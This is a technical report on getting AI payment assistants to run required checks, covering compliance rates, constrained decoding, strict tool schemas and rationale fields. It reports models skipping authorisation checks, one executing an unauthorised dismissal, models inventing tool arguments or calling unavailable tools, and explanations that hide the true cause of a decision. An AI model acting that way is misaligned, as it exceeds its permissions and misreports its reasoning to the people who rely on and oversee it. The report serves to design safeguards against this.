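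A second experiment gives better evidence about the effect of instructions. Zhao and Lin wrote 24 new tasks and fixed them before running any model. In 12 of them, a rule protected a record that the model might try to read. They ran the tasks with the plain request and again with a short checklist that named the policy and the conditions to confirm, but not the answers. With the checklist, success on the 12 tasks with protected records rose from 86.1% to 100% for Astra, from 58.3% to 100% for Neon and from 66.7% to 100% for Opus 5.5. On the other 12 tasks, where the rules restricted only actions, all the models passed every time even without the checklist.

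Models do much worse when the relevant rule is one of hundreds. *HANDBOOK.md* (Panavas, Minus et al., 2026) gave models 65 office tasks, each governed by a company handbook of 20 to 124 pages. The best configuration, Claude Fable 5 at its highest thinking setting, met every requirement in 36.2% of trials. This doesn't measure how often models skip checks, because a task has about 13 requirements on average and most aren't checks. Allowing one failed requirement per trial roughly doubled the leading models' scores. But in some of the failures, the model did skip a check. In one task, the handbook allowed a request to an insurer only if the patient's lab results were less than six months old. The results were one day too old, and the date was in the file's name. Gemini 3.5 Flash sent the request without opening the file.

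More thinking didn't reliably improve scores. The highest thinking setting added 2 percentage points to Fable 5's score, added nothing to GPT-5.5's and lowered the score of GLM 5.2, an open Chinese model.

### Whether clear instructions are enough

There is a good case that a capable model with a clear instruction doesn't need to be forced to run a check. On Zhao and Lin's evidence, current models know how to apply a rule about authorisation but fail because they don't anticipate that it applies, and naming the check fixes that. The bank's rule fits in one sentence, unlike a 100-page handbook. The model can also think before an unforced call. Performance is improving quickly too, with the best score on the handbook tasks rising from 21.9% in June 2026 to 36.2% by July.

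Bronder's result is only a weak objection to this, since Qwen3-32B is neither large nor new. The small sample size is a more serious objection. Each model faced the 12 checklist tasks three times, for 36 pairs of runs. Even if those were independent trials, a perfect score would be compatible, at 95% confidence, with a true failure rate of up to 8%. Because the runs repeated the same 12 tasks, even higher failure rates can't be ruled out.

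A checklist also helps only if it names the right check, and a real assistant has several rules to follow. The bank might add a spending limit, a second approval for new payees and a hold on disputed invoices, and each new rule is another the model could miss. *Reason Less, Verify More* (2026) observes that airline-booking tools accept any well-formed call. If the payment tool does the same, compliance depends on the model applying every relevant rule before every change it makes.

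So a frontier model given one short rule will probably skip the check only rarely. Whether that is rare enough depends on the number of payments and how much harm a missed check would do.

### What 99% means over 10,000 payments

Suppose the bank tests its assistant and finds that it screens the payee before 99% of payments. Over 10,000 payments, it would skip the check 100 times on average. If the skips are independent, the chance that a run of *n* payments contains none is 0.99ⁿ, which falls below one half at the 69th payment and is about 2 in 10⁴⁴ for 10,000 payments. To have a 99% chance of no skips in 10,000 payments, the bank would need a skipping rate of about one in a million.

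A skipped check may cause no loss, because most payees are honest. If the model skips 1% of checks at random, and one payment in 500 would fail the screening, about one bad payment gets through in every 50,000. Some businesses could accept that, particularly if they can reverse the payment.

But a model may not skip checks at random. In one of the handbook tasks, a vice-president emailed an order to dismiss an employee immediately, although the handbook required written authorisation from one of two other people. GPT-5.5 carried out the dismissal in every trial that Panavas and colleagues examined. A model could comply 99% of the time overall and still fail every time on one kind of message. A fraudster could search for that kind by rewording an invoice until one version gets through. The bank could then learn almost nothing from its 99% about the payments that the screening is meant to catch,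 because that figure would reflect its ordinary customers.

The rate also depends on the test conditions. Bronder's Qwen setup made unsupported claims in 21 of 64 cases in one experiment and in 33 of 512 in another, on tasks of the same general kind. A new model version or a reworded prompt could raise or lower the bank's figure. Even the same prompt can give different results on different runs. Qwen made an unsupported claim on 31 prompts, but on 29 of them it did so with only one of the two random seeds. In *MANTRA*'s telecoms tasks, GPT-5.4-mini succeeded at least once in five attempts on 71% of the tasks, but all five times on only 45%.

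A model that skips no checks in testing may still skip some in use. Gemma skipped none in 512 responses, but its true skip rate could be as high as 0.58%, at 95% confidence, or 58 unscreened payments in 10,000. As a rule of thumb, *n* independent trials without a failure rule out failure rates above about 3/*n* at that confidence level. The bank would need roughly 30,000 trials without a skip to show that its assistant skips fewer than one screening in 10,000, and would have to repeat them whenever it changed the model.

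A compliance rate estimates how often the model runs the check, while a guarantee covers every run, including untested ones. More testing can narrow the estimate but can't turn it into a guarantee, because the model can still generate `send_payment` without a screening. The bank gets a guarantee only if that output can't send a payment on its own. Panavas and colleagues reach the same view and recommend, for the near term, enforcing hard controls outside the model. With a gate in the application, an unscreened payment can't go out, however often the model skips the screening. That depends on the application's code being correct and on there being no other route to the payment system, but not on what the model generates.

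## What a schema guarantees about a call's contents

Strict mode guarantees the form of a call, rather than just making the correct form likely. If the model makes the screening call, the payee will be a string and the amount will be a number. But when tool choice is automatic, strict mode doesn't ensure that the model makes the call at all. Both the strength of the guarantee and its narrow scope result from constrained decoding, the method strict mode uses.

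### Constrained decoding, step by step

Before a model generates a token, it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. With no constraint, it could pick any of them, including one that breaks the format. According to OpenAI's *Introducing Structured Outputs in the API* (2024), training a model to understand complicated schemas got it to 93% on the company's benchmark for following them. Constrained decoding took it to 100%, by blocking every token that would break the schema:

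1. Before generation starts, the provider's software compiles the schema into a grammar, a set of rules that define which texts are valid.
2. Given the text *s* generated so far, the software finds A(*s*), the set of tokens that can come next and still leave some way to finish with a valid text.
3. It sets the probability of every other token to zero. This is called masking.
4. It divides each remaining probability by their sum, so that they add up to 1 again.
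5. It samples a token from these new probabilities, adds it to *s* and goes back to step 2, until the call is complete.

If p(t | s) is the model's own probability for token *t* after text *s*, the probability after masking is:

```
p'(t | s) = p(t | s) / (sum of p(u | s) over all u in A(s))    if t is in A(s)
p'(t | s) = 0                                                  otherwise
```

The software has to recompute A(*s*) after every token, because an opening brace is valid at the start of a call but not in the middle of a field name. Suppose the model has written `{"payee": "Halden Marine", "amount": `. The schema requires a number here, so A(*s*) includes the digits and the minus sign but no letters or quotation marks. The model can't write "eighteen thousand", but it can still write 18400, 81400 or -5, because the grammar contains nothing about the invoice.

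Masking also doesn't change the relative probabilities of the allowed tokens. If one token was four times as likely as another before masking, it still is afterwards. So masking adds no information about which valid value is correct.

### A required field with no honest answer

In an invented example, the bank adds a required true-or-false field, `identity_verified`, to the screening tool. The model has to fill it in when nothing in the conversation shows whether anyone has verified the customer's identity. For simplicity, each possible reply is a single token. The model assigns a probability of 0.90 to asking the customer, 0.08 to "true" and 0.02 to "false".

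The schema doesn't allow a question, so masking removes that option and its 0.90 probability. The probability of "true" becomes 0.08 / (0.08 + 0.02) = 0.8, and the probability of "false" becomes 0.2. A model that would have asked the customer nine times out of ten now reports a verified identity four times out of five. When the application receives "true", it has no sign that a question was by far the most likely reply. The 0.8 comes from rescaling the two remaining probabilities, so it doesn't estimate the chance that someone verified the customer.

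Now let the field also accept "unknown". The model reads the schema, so some of the probability that went to asking may move to the new value:

| Version of the field | Ask | "unknown" | "true" | "false" | "true" after masking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only "true" and "false" allowed | 0.90 | not allowed | 0.08 | 0.02 | 0.80 |
| "unknown" allowed, model favours it | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.08 | 0.02 | 0.20 |
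| "unknown" allowed, model rarely picks it | 0.89 | 0.01 | 0.08 | 0.02 | 0.73 |

In the second row, the model writes "unknown" three times out of four. Without that option, every valid call would make a claim that the model has no basis for. But one call in five in that row still contains an unsupported "true", and in the third row adding "unknown" hardly helps. A model could also write "unknown" when the customer has passed verification. The extra value helps only if the application treats "unknown" as a reason to stop and ask.

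The simplified one-token example is closest to a forced call, where the model can't ask the customer a question first. Under automatic choice, the model can still ask instead of starting a call, because strict mode constrains it only inside one. Once a model has chosen to start a call and written `"identity_verified": `, masking changes little, because even an unconstrained model would rarely stop there to ask a question. But the model must still choose between "true" and "false". So most of the harm comes from combining a forced call with a field that has no accurate value, and a developer can change either one.

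OpenAI's documentation page *Structured outputs* warns that the model always tries to follow the schema and can therefore hallucinate when the input is unrelated to it. The page suggests telling the model to return empty values in that case. In *Structured output generating meaningless data*, a thread about the same problem on OpenAI's developer forum, one reply suggests letting the model choose between two sub-schemas, one for the data and one for a result such as "insufficient_info". The application can then detect a missing answer, which it couldn't do if the model filled the field with a plausible default. OpenAI doesn't accept such a choice at the top level of a schema, so the developer has to put it inside a field.

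A related experiment gives some support for an option like "unknown". *Fabrication After Tool Failure* (2026) studied models that had called a tool correctly but received nothing usable, and compared instructions for stopping them from inventing a value. The instructions that worked named a state the model could be in instead of answering. The experiment tested answers to users, not fields in a call, so it supports the option only by analogy.

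### When masking picks the wrong valid value

Masking can do damage even when the schema contains an honest value. Suppose the bank restricts `payee` to "Halden Marine", "Orrin Freight" and "not_listed", so that the model can't invent a company. The invoice comes from Halden Marine Trading, so the right value is "not_listed". Again with invented numbers, the model begins with "Halden Marine" with probability 0.95 and with "not_listed" with probability 0.05. After "Halden Marine", it continues with "Trading" 99% of the time and ends the name 1% of the time.

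At the first step, masking blocks neither option, because "Halden Marine" is the start of a valid value. At the second step, it blocks "Trading", so the model can only end the name. As a result, 95% of the calls name Halden Marine, although an unconstrained model would have given that name less than 1% of the time. The list was meant to prevent invented payees, but in nearly all of these calls it replaces an unknown company with a trusted one.

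Park, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Grammar-Aligned Decoding*, set out to remove this distortion. Their target is the distribution of outputs one would get by letting the model write freely, throwing away every invalid output and keeping the rest. To sample from it one token at a time, the software has to weight each token by c, the probability that the model would go on to finish with a valid text if nothing constrained it after that token:

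```
q(t | s) = p(t | s) · c(s, t) / (sum of p(u | s) · c(s, u) over all tokens u)
```

Ordinary masking in effect treats c as 1 whenever it is above zero, which gave "not_listed" a probability of 0.05 in the payee example. The actual values of c are 0.01 for "Halden Marine" and 1 for "not_listed". Using these values, the weights are 0.95 × 0.01 = 0.0095 and 0.05 × 1 = 0.05, so the model writes "not_listed" with probability 0.05 / 0.0595, or about 0.84.

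The effect occurs in real models. Park and colleagues prompted Mixtral-8x7B, an open model, for a binary string ending in 1, and it produced one about 90% of the time. They then imposed a grammar that accepts any five-digit binary string starting with 1, but only 00000 among those starting with 0. The share of outputs ending in 1 fell to 30%, because whenever the model began with a 0, the grammar forced the other four digits to be 0 too.

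Nobody can compute c exactly, since that would mean adding up the probabilities of every possible continuation. Park and colleagues estimate it from earlier samples. Each time the model generates an output, their algorithm records how much probability lay on blocked tokens along the way and lowers its estimate for that path. The estimates become exact in the limit, but on the first sample the method is no better than masking. *Constrained Sampling for Language Models Should Be Easy* (2025) notes that it can take thousands of samples to start converging, which is too many for a bank that needs a single screening call.

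Özgü, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Parser Already Knows*, do that work before the first request. They take 1,000 unconstrained outputs for a grammar, note which are valid, and fit a small statistical model that predicts c from the next token and the grammar software's current state. Fitting takes at most five minutes. They tested the method on 14 grammars for formulas about binary numbers. Their simplest full version came at least as close to the target distribution as masking did on 12 of the 14, and it averaged 2.5 seconds per output across them all, against 3.0 for masking and 16.6 for the method of Park and colleagues. They used Mistral-7B, an old and small model, and their only other test was on four database queries, so it is unclear how much the correction would help with tool calls. *GrammarRL* (2026) instead trains the model with the grammar already in force, rewarding it for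 the complete outputs it produces.

OpenAI describes its strict mode as plain masking. Even a perfect correction wouldn't change the result in the identity example. When each reply is a single token, c is 1 for "true" and "false" and 0 for asking, so the corrected probability of "true" is still 0.8. Grammar-aligned decoding restores the model's original relative probabilities among the valid outputs. It can't add an honest option that the schema lacks or fix probabilities that favor the wrong answer.

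### What strict mode secures, and when

Anthropic's *Strict tool use* illustrates the guarantee with a booking tool that takes the number of passengers as an input. Strict mode ensures that the model writes the number 2 rather than the string "two" or "2", either of which could break the function. It also prevents the model from leaving out a required field, choosing a value outside an enumerated list, or calling a tool that doesn't exist.

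The definition of `screen_payee` at the start of the report doesn't qualify for strict mode, because both OpenAI and Anthropic require the schema to forbid extra fields. In Anthropic's format, a version that qualifies, with the identity field added, looks like this:

```json
{
  "name": "screen_payee",
  "description": "Screens a payee for a payment of a given amount. Call this before send_payment. Use \"unknown\" if no verification result appears in the conversation.",
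  "strict": true,
  "input_schema": {
    "type": "object",
    "properties": {
      "payee": {"type": "string"},
      "amount": {"type": "number"},
      "identity_verified": {"type": "string", "enum": ["true", "false", "unknown"]}
    },
    "required": ["payee", "amount", "identity_verified"],
    "additionalProperties": false
  }
}
```

The guarantee extends only to the parts of JSON Schema that the provider supports, and the two companies support different parts:

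| Feature | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum and maximum for numbers | supported | not supported |
| Schemas that refer to themselves | supported | not supported |
| Optional fields | none; the developer allows `null` instead | up to 24 per request |
| Enumerated values | up to 1,000 per schema | supported, but capitals may differ |
| Pattern for a string | supported | simple patterns only |

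On Claude, strict mode can't stop the model from screening a payment of minus €5, because Anthropic's API returns an error if the schema sets a minimum. Anthropic's *Structured outputs* explains that most of the schema helpers in its client libraries avoid this error by moving the limit from the schema into the field's description. Some of them then check the response against the original schema. Without that check, the minimum is only an instruction, which the model might not follow.

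Anthropic also limits schema complexity, because a complex schema can produce a very large grammar. A request can have at most 20 strict tools and 16 parameters that accept more than one type, and grammar compilation times out after 180 seconds. These limits are unlikely to affect a bank with two tools, but they could matter for an assistant with fifty. In that case, Anthropic advises reserving strict mode for tools where a violation would cause real problems, and a required check is one of those tools.

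Anthropic doesn't guarantee the capitalisation of enumerated values, and the change typically affects the first letter of a word after a space. If one of the bank's values were "not verified" and the application stopped the payment only on that exact string, "not Verified" would not stop it. It is safer to ignore capitals when comparing values, and to allow the payment only on the one value that permits it.

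At both companies, a refusal or a token limit can end the response before the model has produced a valid call. Claude's refusals arrive with HTTP status code 200, which means success, so an application that checks only the code won't notice them. Truncation is more dangerous if the application tries to repair broken JSON. If the response stops after `"amount": 184` and the software adds the missing brackets, the bank will screen a payment of €184 even if the model was partway through writing a larger number.

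A developer who relies on the default may not get strict mode. If `strict` is unset in OpenAI's Responses API, OpenAI tries to convert the schema into one that qualifies. If it can't, it falls back to best-effort calls without an error, and the only sign is that the tool in the response shows `strict: false`. The older Chat Completions API is non-strict unless the developer asks otherwise. For a required check, it is better to set `strict` to true explicitly, because an unsuitable schema then causes an error instead of a silent fallback. Even then, if a fine-tuned model (one that a developer has trained further) makes several calls in a turn, strict mode is disabled for those calls.

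Developers who run open models depend on the serving software instead. According to *Tool Calling*, the guide for the widely used open-source server vLLM, calls made in the forced modes always follow the schema. Under automatic choice, vLLM enforces the schema only if at least one tool sets `strict` to true, a server-wide switch is on (as it is by default) and the model's parser supports enforcement. Otherwise, vLLM extracts calls from the model's raw text, and they may be malformed. A developer who moves the same model and request to another host could therefore lose the guarantee, even if the application's code stays the same.

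Hosting can also affect whether the model makes a call at all. vLLM's *Chasing 100% Accuracy* investigates why Kimi K2, an earlier model from Moonshot AI, made no tool calls in response to some requests that should have led to them. One cause was a missing setting, which should have added the marker for the start of the model's turn. Without that marker, the model continued the conversation as plain text. It makes sense to test the schema on the exact host, software version and model that the application will use, and to validate every call in code even when strict mode is on. One developer in the OpenAI forum thread reported an invalid email address in a field whose schema required a valid one, although OpenAI lists that format as supported.

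### Well formed, true and relevant

vLLM's guide sums up the guarantee for a named tool as "a validly-parsable function call - not a high-quality one". A well-formed call can still be false or concern the wrong payment. Suppose the invoice is from Halden Marine Trading for €18,400, and nobody has verified the customer's identity:

| Payee | Amount | Identity verified | Well formed | True | About the right payment |
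|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Halden Marine Trading | "about 18,400" | "false" | no | yes | yes |
| Halden Marine Trading | 18400 | "true" | yes | no | yes |
| Halden Marine | 18400 | "false" | yes | yes | no |
| Halden Marine Trading | 18400 | "false" | yes | yes | yes |

Strict mode rules out the first row and accepts the other three. To reject the second, the application needs a record of whether the verification took place. To reject the third, it needs to know which payment the screening is for and compare the two. The schema contains neither fact, and adding more fields doesn't help because the model supplies their values too. This includes a rationale field, where the model must write a reason, because a grammar accepts any string there.

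Strict mode could even make a bad call harder to notice. Without it, a model that has no amount to enter might write "not stated", and the bank's software would fail on it and alert someone. In strict mode the model has to write a number, and the call succeeds. The schema should therefore include a value that means "not stated". Leaving strict mode off wouldn't reliably solve the problem, because the model can invent a number without it too.

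### Invented arguments

Models can invent arguments when they lack the information. Zhao, Li and colleagues (*Calibration is the Bottleneck*, 2026) ran 26 models on the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard, a standard benchmark for tool calls. In 200 of its conversations, the user's message leaves out a value that a tool requires, and the model should ask for it. In one of these conversations, a model instead called the tool with the made-up value "my_token". The benchmark then supplied the missing value in the next message, as it always does, and the model finished the task. The benchmark passed the run because the final state was correct.

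Here is how often some of the models asked at any point in the conversation:

| Model | Asked for information |
|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 85.0% |
| Qwen3-32B | 84.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | 84.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 44.0% |
| Hammer-2.1-7B | 0.5% |

A model that didn't ask might have refused or written something that fits no category, so the remainder doesn't measure how often models invented information. Size isn't what makes a model ask, since Qwen3-8B asked as often as a model four times as large. Training for tool use can even make a model less likely to ask. The largest model in the xLAM-2 family, which Salesforce trained specifically to call tools, had the best overall score of any open model, at 77.5%, but the share of these conversations it passed was 66 percentage points higher than the share in which it asked a question. All these models are older than GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4, and newer ones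 may well ask more often, but a developer can't infer that from a high score on a tool-calling benchmark.

In a second set of conversations, the benchmark withheld a whole tool for one turn, and the right response was to say that the request couldn't be carried out. Two people reviewed a sample of the failures, and in 92.3% of those from the 8-billion-parameter xLAM-2 model, the model had called the missing tool. Strict mode would have blocked those calls because it allows only the names of tools in the request, but it would still have accepted "my_token", which is a valid string.

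Zhao and colleagues also tried using code to catch invented values. Their detector flags a call if it names a tool that isn't available or contains a value that the model was never given. In one version, the program withdrew the first flagged call and queried the model again, telling it not to call a tool in that turn. The models then asked or declined more often, but nearly every family completed fewer conversations correctly. In the other version, the program replaced the call with a fixed reply, and accuracy held steady or improved. That version acted only on the turn where the information was missing. The researchers knew which turn that was from the benchmark, but a bank wouldn't. The detector also wouldn't flag a call that screens Halden Marine if the customer's message used that name for Halden Marine Trading.

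### Letting code supply known values

The more reliable remedy is to stop asking the model for values the application already has. OpenAI recommends this in its guide to function calling, using a refund as an example. If the customer has chosen an order from a menu, the refund tool shouldn't have a field for the order number. The model calls `submit_refund()` with no arguments, and the developer's code adds the number.

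The bank could treat most of its screening call the same way. If the customer has opened an invoice in the bank's app, the application knows which one it is. It can read the payee, the account number and the amount from the invoice record, and the identity status from the login session. The tool then shrinks to this:

```python
def screen_payee():                      # the model supplies nothing
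    invoice = session.open_invoice
    return screening_service.check(
        payee=invoice.payee,
        account=invoice.account_number,
        amount=invoice.amount,
        identity_verified=session.identity_verified,
    )
```

The model can no longer write "true" for a verification that never happened, or shorten "Halden Marine Trading" to "Halden Marine". This also removes one drawback of forcing the call, that the arguments can get worse when the model skips thinking.

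If another language model read the payee's name off a scanned invoice, the error may have moved into the invoice record. If the customer has several open invoices, the model has to select one. The bank can give it a list of their identifiers, and strict mode then ensures that the model selects a real invoice, though it may be the wrong one. Before making the payment, the application could show the customer the payee and amount it has looked up, which would catch some of these mistakes.

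Some values exist only in the conversation, such as a customer's explanation, given over several messages, of why an invoice has a new account number. The model has to fill in any field for such a value, so "unknown" is worth including as an option. But developers can often have code record the value instead. If the bank needs the customer to confirm the payee's account details, the app can show a button and record the click, so the model doesn't have to interpret whether "yes, that should be fine" was a confirmation.

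Taken far enough, this leaves the model to decide only when to request the screening. If the bank wants a screening before every payment, the application can run it without waiting for the model to request it.

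## Whether a schema can force reasoning

Code can look up a payee, an amount and an identity status, but it can't easily judge whether a payment looks wrong. For instance, the screening returned "clear" for the genuine Halden Marine invoice with a new account number and a one-hour deadline. To catch such cases, the bank might add a second required check, a tool called `assess_payment`. The model has to enter a decision, "pay" or "review", and give its reasons in a rationale field. The bank hopes that having to write reasons will force the model to think.

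That hope runs together three different things:

- text that looks like reasoning
- computation that affects the decision, wherever in the model it happens
- a faithful account of that computation, meaning one that names what actually drove the decision

A schema can require only the text, and even "This payment has been assessed in line with policy" would satisfy it.

Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick (2026), in *The Format Tax*, gave GPT-5.4-nano competition mathematics problems and enforced an XML format with one field for reasoning and one for the answer. The model often filled the answer field with placeholders such as "Proceed to solve by algebraic constraints." and never did the calculation. Its accuracy was 88.9% in free text but 29.5% in this format, even though the output was valid. A drop this large occurred only with this model and only in formats other than JSON. Its predecessor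 scored 86.7% on the same prompt.

### The same rationale before and after the decision

Suppose the assistant produces one of these two calls for the Halden Marine invoice:

```
A  {"rationale": "Known supplier, but new account number and one-hour deadline.",
    "decision": "review"}

B  {"decision": "review",
    "rationale": "Known supplier, but new account number and one-hour deadline."}
```

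The fields and their contents are identical. JSON Schema ignores the order of fields, so a validator accepts both, and anyone who reads them later in a database can't tell them apart. But the model generated them differently. If *x* is the conversation so far, *r* the rationale and *d* the decision, then:

```
A   p(r, d | x) = p(r | x) · p(d | r, x)
B   p(d, r | x) = p(d | x) · p(r | d, x)
```

In A, the rationale is part of the input when the model generates the decision. In B, the model generates "review" before it writes any of the rationale, so the rationale can't have influenced the decision. Instead, the decision influences the rationale. If the model had generated "pay", it would probably have written a reason for paying.

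Schema A lets the rationale affect the decision but doesn't ensure that it will. If the model would choose "review" whatever the rationale said, the rationale in A has no more effect than the one in B. With schema B, the model may have worked through the invoice in its thinking before it started the call, so its decision isn't necessarily thoughtless.

The order of the reasoning and answer fields can affect accuracy on questions that take several steps. Castillo (2024), in *Structured outputs: don't put the cart before the horse*, tested GPT-4o on a set of reasoning puzzles with the fields in both orders. It answered 46.7% correctly with the reasoning first and 33.3% with the answer first. The confidence intervals overlap, but both conditions used the same puzzles, and a paired test gave a p-value below 0.01.

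Putting the justification before the verdict may make little difference on easier questions. In the fact-checking study *Reasoning or Rationalization?* (2026), Qwen3-8B scored 89.5% with the verdict first and 88.0% with the justification first. The study also tested LLaDA-8B, a diffusion model, which fills in its whole output over several steps instead of writing from left to right. Its verdict settled within the first few steps even when the justification came first on the page. In such a model, a field's position is weak evidence of when the model computed its content.

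A developer also can't assume that a model generates the fields in the order the schema lists them. A user in *Output order in structured outputs*, a thread on Google's developer forum from the time of Gemini 2.0, reported that the interface generated fields alphabetically. That would put "answer" before "reasoning", which could explain why Castillo, in *The good, the bad, and the ugly of Gemini’s structured outputs*, found double-digit drops in accuracy with a schema that listed the reasoning first. Alphabetical order would also put the bank's "decision" before its "rationale". In the GPT-4o experiment, Castillo's code checked the order of the fields in each raw reply and tried again if it differed from the intended order. An application could do the same.

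### The case for requiring reasons

The best argument for a rationale field is that a model's own output becomes part of its input. Once the model has written "new account number", those words are in its context when it generates the decision. It has also done more computation by then than if it had generated the decision immediately.

Lin (2026), in *Your Prompt Is Not the Only Prompt*, found a large effect from one added field. The task was to sort 48 short workplace messages into four categories according to how they argue, for example conclusion first and then the reason. The category names were invented words, so a model had to use the definitions in the schema. Lin then added a required reasoning field before the label:

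| Model | Thinking | Label only | Reasoning field, then label |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | none | 77.1% | 97.9% |
| GPT-5.4 | off | 80.0% | 100% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | off | 53.8% | 77.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | off | 82.9% | 97.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | medium | 81.7% | 99.2% |

The last row is surprising because turning on thinking didn't improve Sonnet 4.6's score, while the rationale field added 17.5 points. Thinking therefore doesn't always make the field redundant, though the model may have thought very little about such short messages. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 scored at least 97.9% without the field, so they had little room to improve. The test was also narrow, with 48 messages of one kind.

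A developer can also provide a separate tool for reasoning. Anthropic's *The "think" tool* (March 2025) describes one that performs no action. Willison (2025), in *The "think" tool*, reproduces its definition, which has a single required string called `thought`. According to the description given to the model, the tool won't obtain new information or change the database, so any benefit has to come from writing the thought.

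Anthropic tested the tool with Claude 3.7 Sonnet on τ-bench, a set of simulated customer-service conversations with detailed company policies. On the airline tasks, the model succeeded 37.0% of the time without the tool and 57.0% with the tool and a prompt giving examples of how to reason about airline requests. Without those examples, the tool helped much less, about as much as ordinary extended thinking. On the retail tasks, where the policy is simpler, the tool alone raised the success rate from 78.3% to 81.2%. On SWE-bench, a set of software-engineering tasks, the tool added 1.6% on average.

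Much of the airline gain therefore seems to come from telling the model what to think about. The model chose when to use the tool, so the results don't show that forcing a call works as well. Anthropic saw no improvement when a task needed only one tool call, or when there were few rules to follow. In December 2025 it added a note recommending extended thinking over a dedicated tool in most cases, because thinking had improved since the original post.

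*Think-Augmented Function Calling* (Wei, Peng and colleagues, 2026) puts the reasoning inside every call by adding a `think` field to each function, and to individual arguments that a formula rates as complex. Software removes these fields before running the function. On ToolBench, a benchmark built on more than 16,000 real web services, the average share of completed tasks rose for all seven models, but only by 1.7 to 2.5 percentage points. When GPT-4o compared the arguments from the two methods, it preferred the ones written with a `think` field 69.6% of the time and the ordinary ones 18.2% of the time. Better-looking arguments evidently did not lead to many more completed tasks. The gain may be small because the baseline already let the models reason in text between actions. Wei and colleagues also used validation results to refine the descriptions of the `think` fields, which may account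 for part of the gain.

A field can help more when it requires a particular intermediate result. In *Externalized CPDAG Summaries Improve LLM Causal Deduction* (2026), models had to work out whether a causal claim follows from given information. The method has the model write a summary of a graph that records which causal directions are settled and which remain open. For Qwen3.5-27B, this raised the F1 score, which penalizes both missed and false "yes" answers, from 77.5 to 86.5. A version that reasoned in prose over two turns scored 67.6, worse than with no added structure. Gemma 4 31B gained only 2 points from the graph summary.

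The bank could copy the idea by asking for specific findings, such as how the invoice differs from the last five, instead of general reasons. *SEAR* (Zhang, Zheng and Xu, 2026) does something similar in a system that grades other models' responses and fills in database tables. The description of the first field in each table's schema is an instruction to state the task, derive the later values step by step and check them for consistency. The software deletes this field before storing the rest. Reasoning in separate requests would have raised the number of requests from four to eight.

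### Whether the format lowers accuracy

A required format could also make reasoning worse. Tam, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Let Me Speak Freely?*, compared free text with formats such as JSON on five models of the time and found that stricter formats generally hurt reasoning. On classification tasks, JSON often did as well as free text or better. One of the worst JSON results, on a task that involved joining the last letters of several words, was due to field order. GPT-3.5 Turbo put the answer before the reason in every JSON-mode reply.

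Kurt replied in *Say What You Mean* in November 2024 for .txt, which sells structured-generation software. One of the JSON prompts in the original study told the model to use "the tool" without saying what the tool was or which fields to fill in. Kurt reran three tasks on Llama 3 8B with better prompts, and the structured version scored slightly higher on each, for example 77% against 73% on the last-letter task. A vendor has an obvious interest in that result, but the criticism of the prompts is fair. In one version, Kurt's format required between 30 and 250 characters of reasoning before the answer, which enforces the length of the text but not its content.

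The 2026 studies suggest that both sides had a point. Fan (2026), in *Capacity, Not Format*, gave four models 100 hard competition mathematics problems and asked for the answer in increasingly elaborate JSON:

| Requested output | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Claude Haiku 4.5 | GPT-4o | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free text, step by step | 92.3% | 86.0% | 56.3% | 59.0% |
| Answer field only | 91.7% | 89.7% | 17.0% | 53.7% |
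| One reasoning field and an answer | 95.7% | 90.3% | 58.7% | 58.3% |
| A list of structured steps | 93.7% | 86.0% | 54.3% | 47.1% |
| A large nested schema | 93.0% | 55.3% | 42.3% | 36.3% |

GPT-4o's accuracy fell sharply when the schema had only an answer field and recovered when a single reasoning field was added. A more elaborate schema greatly reduced the weaker models' accuracy. Fan requested these formats in the prompt and didn't enforce them with strict mode, so the models that did well with only an answer field may have reasoned outside it. Sonnet's result for the elaborate schema is also doubtful because two later runs gave 60% and 63%, a difference Fan attributes to changes on the provider's side.

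Haiku's accuracy dropped mostly because the 2,048-token limit cut off 49% of its replies to the large schema. With a limit of 8,192 tokens, its accuracy rose to 84.0%. A long rationale before a decision field can also use up the limit before the model writes the decision, so the bank's application should treat a reply without a decision as "review".

Forced calls reduced accuracy far more. GPT-4o-mini solved 60% of the problems in free text but only 10% when Fan forced it to submit the answer through a tool. The forced replies had no text before the call, and the median length fell from 752 tokens to 328. With automatic tool choice, the model solved 57% but called the tool on only 8 of the 100 problems. GPT-4o-mini rarely produced both the reasoning and the call, while GPT-4o produced both in 70 of its 100 replies.

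Lee and colleagues tested formats that put a reasoning field before the answer, and their six open models still did worse on average than in free text. Asking for the format lowered scores by 3.9 percentage points, and enforcing it with constrained decoding lowered them by another 1.6. Most of the structured replies were shorter than the free-text ones, with a median difference of 162 tokens across all pairs. A reasoning field may therefore elicit less reasoning from a model than free text does.

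Letting the model think before its formatted reply recovered most of the loss, as did having it answer freely and then reformat that answer in a second request. The second request was safer, significantly lowering accuracy in only 2 of 72 comparisons, against 11 for thinking. Nguyen, Silva and colleagues (2026) propose doing both steps in one request, by letting the model write freely until it generates a trigger token and only then constraining the output.

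Newer commercial models mostly don't have the problem. In the same study, Claude Haiku 4.5, Grok 4.1 Fast and GPT-5.4-nano lost little or nothing in JSON. On logic puzzles, the last two gained as much as 13 points, apparently because the template made them work through the constraints. Haiku did much worse in Fan's test, but that test used a far larger schema and a tight token limit. Fan also found that Claude Opus 4.7 dropped from 96.2% to 91.0% on very hard mathematics, a difference of seven problems out of 133 that isn't statistically significant. With thinking on, the drop was smaller, to 94.7%.

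These results all come from mathematics, science and logic tasks, and Lee and colleagues warn against applying theirs to function calling. *When JSON Is Not Enough* (2026) tested a task closer to payments, comparing a plain prompt with a JSON schema for an assistant that takes orders. The schema changed the share of orders the models understood correctly by between −1.7 and +4.3 percentage points. For the bank, lost accuracy is therefore a weak objection to a short rationale field on a current model, but a much stronger one to forcing a call before the model has had a chance to think.

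### Whether the stated reasons drove the decision

Even when writing a rationale improves a model's decisions, the rationale may not give the true reason for a particular decision. In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023), Turpin and colleagues arranged the example questions in a prompt so that the right answer was always "(A)". Models then leaned towards "(A)" on new questions and wrote plausible explanations that almost never mentioned the pattern.

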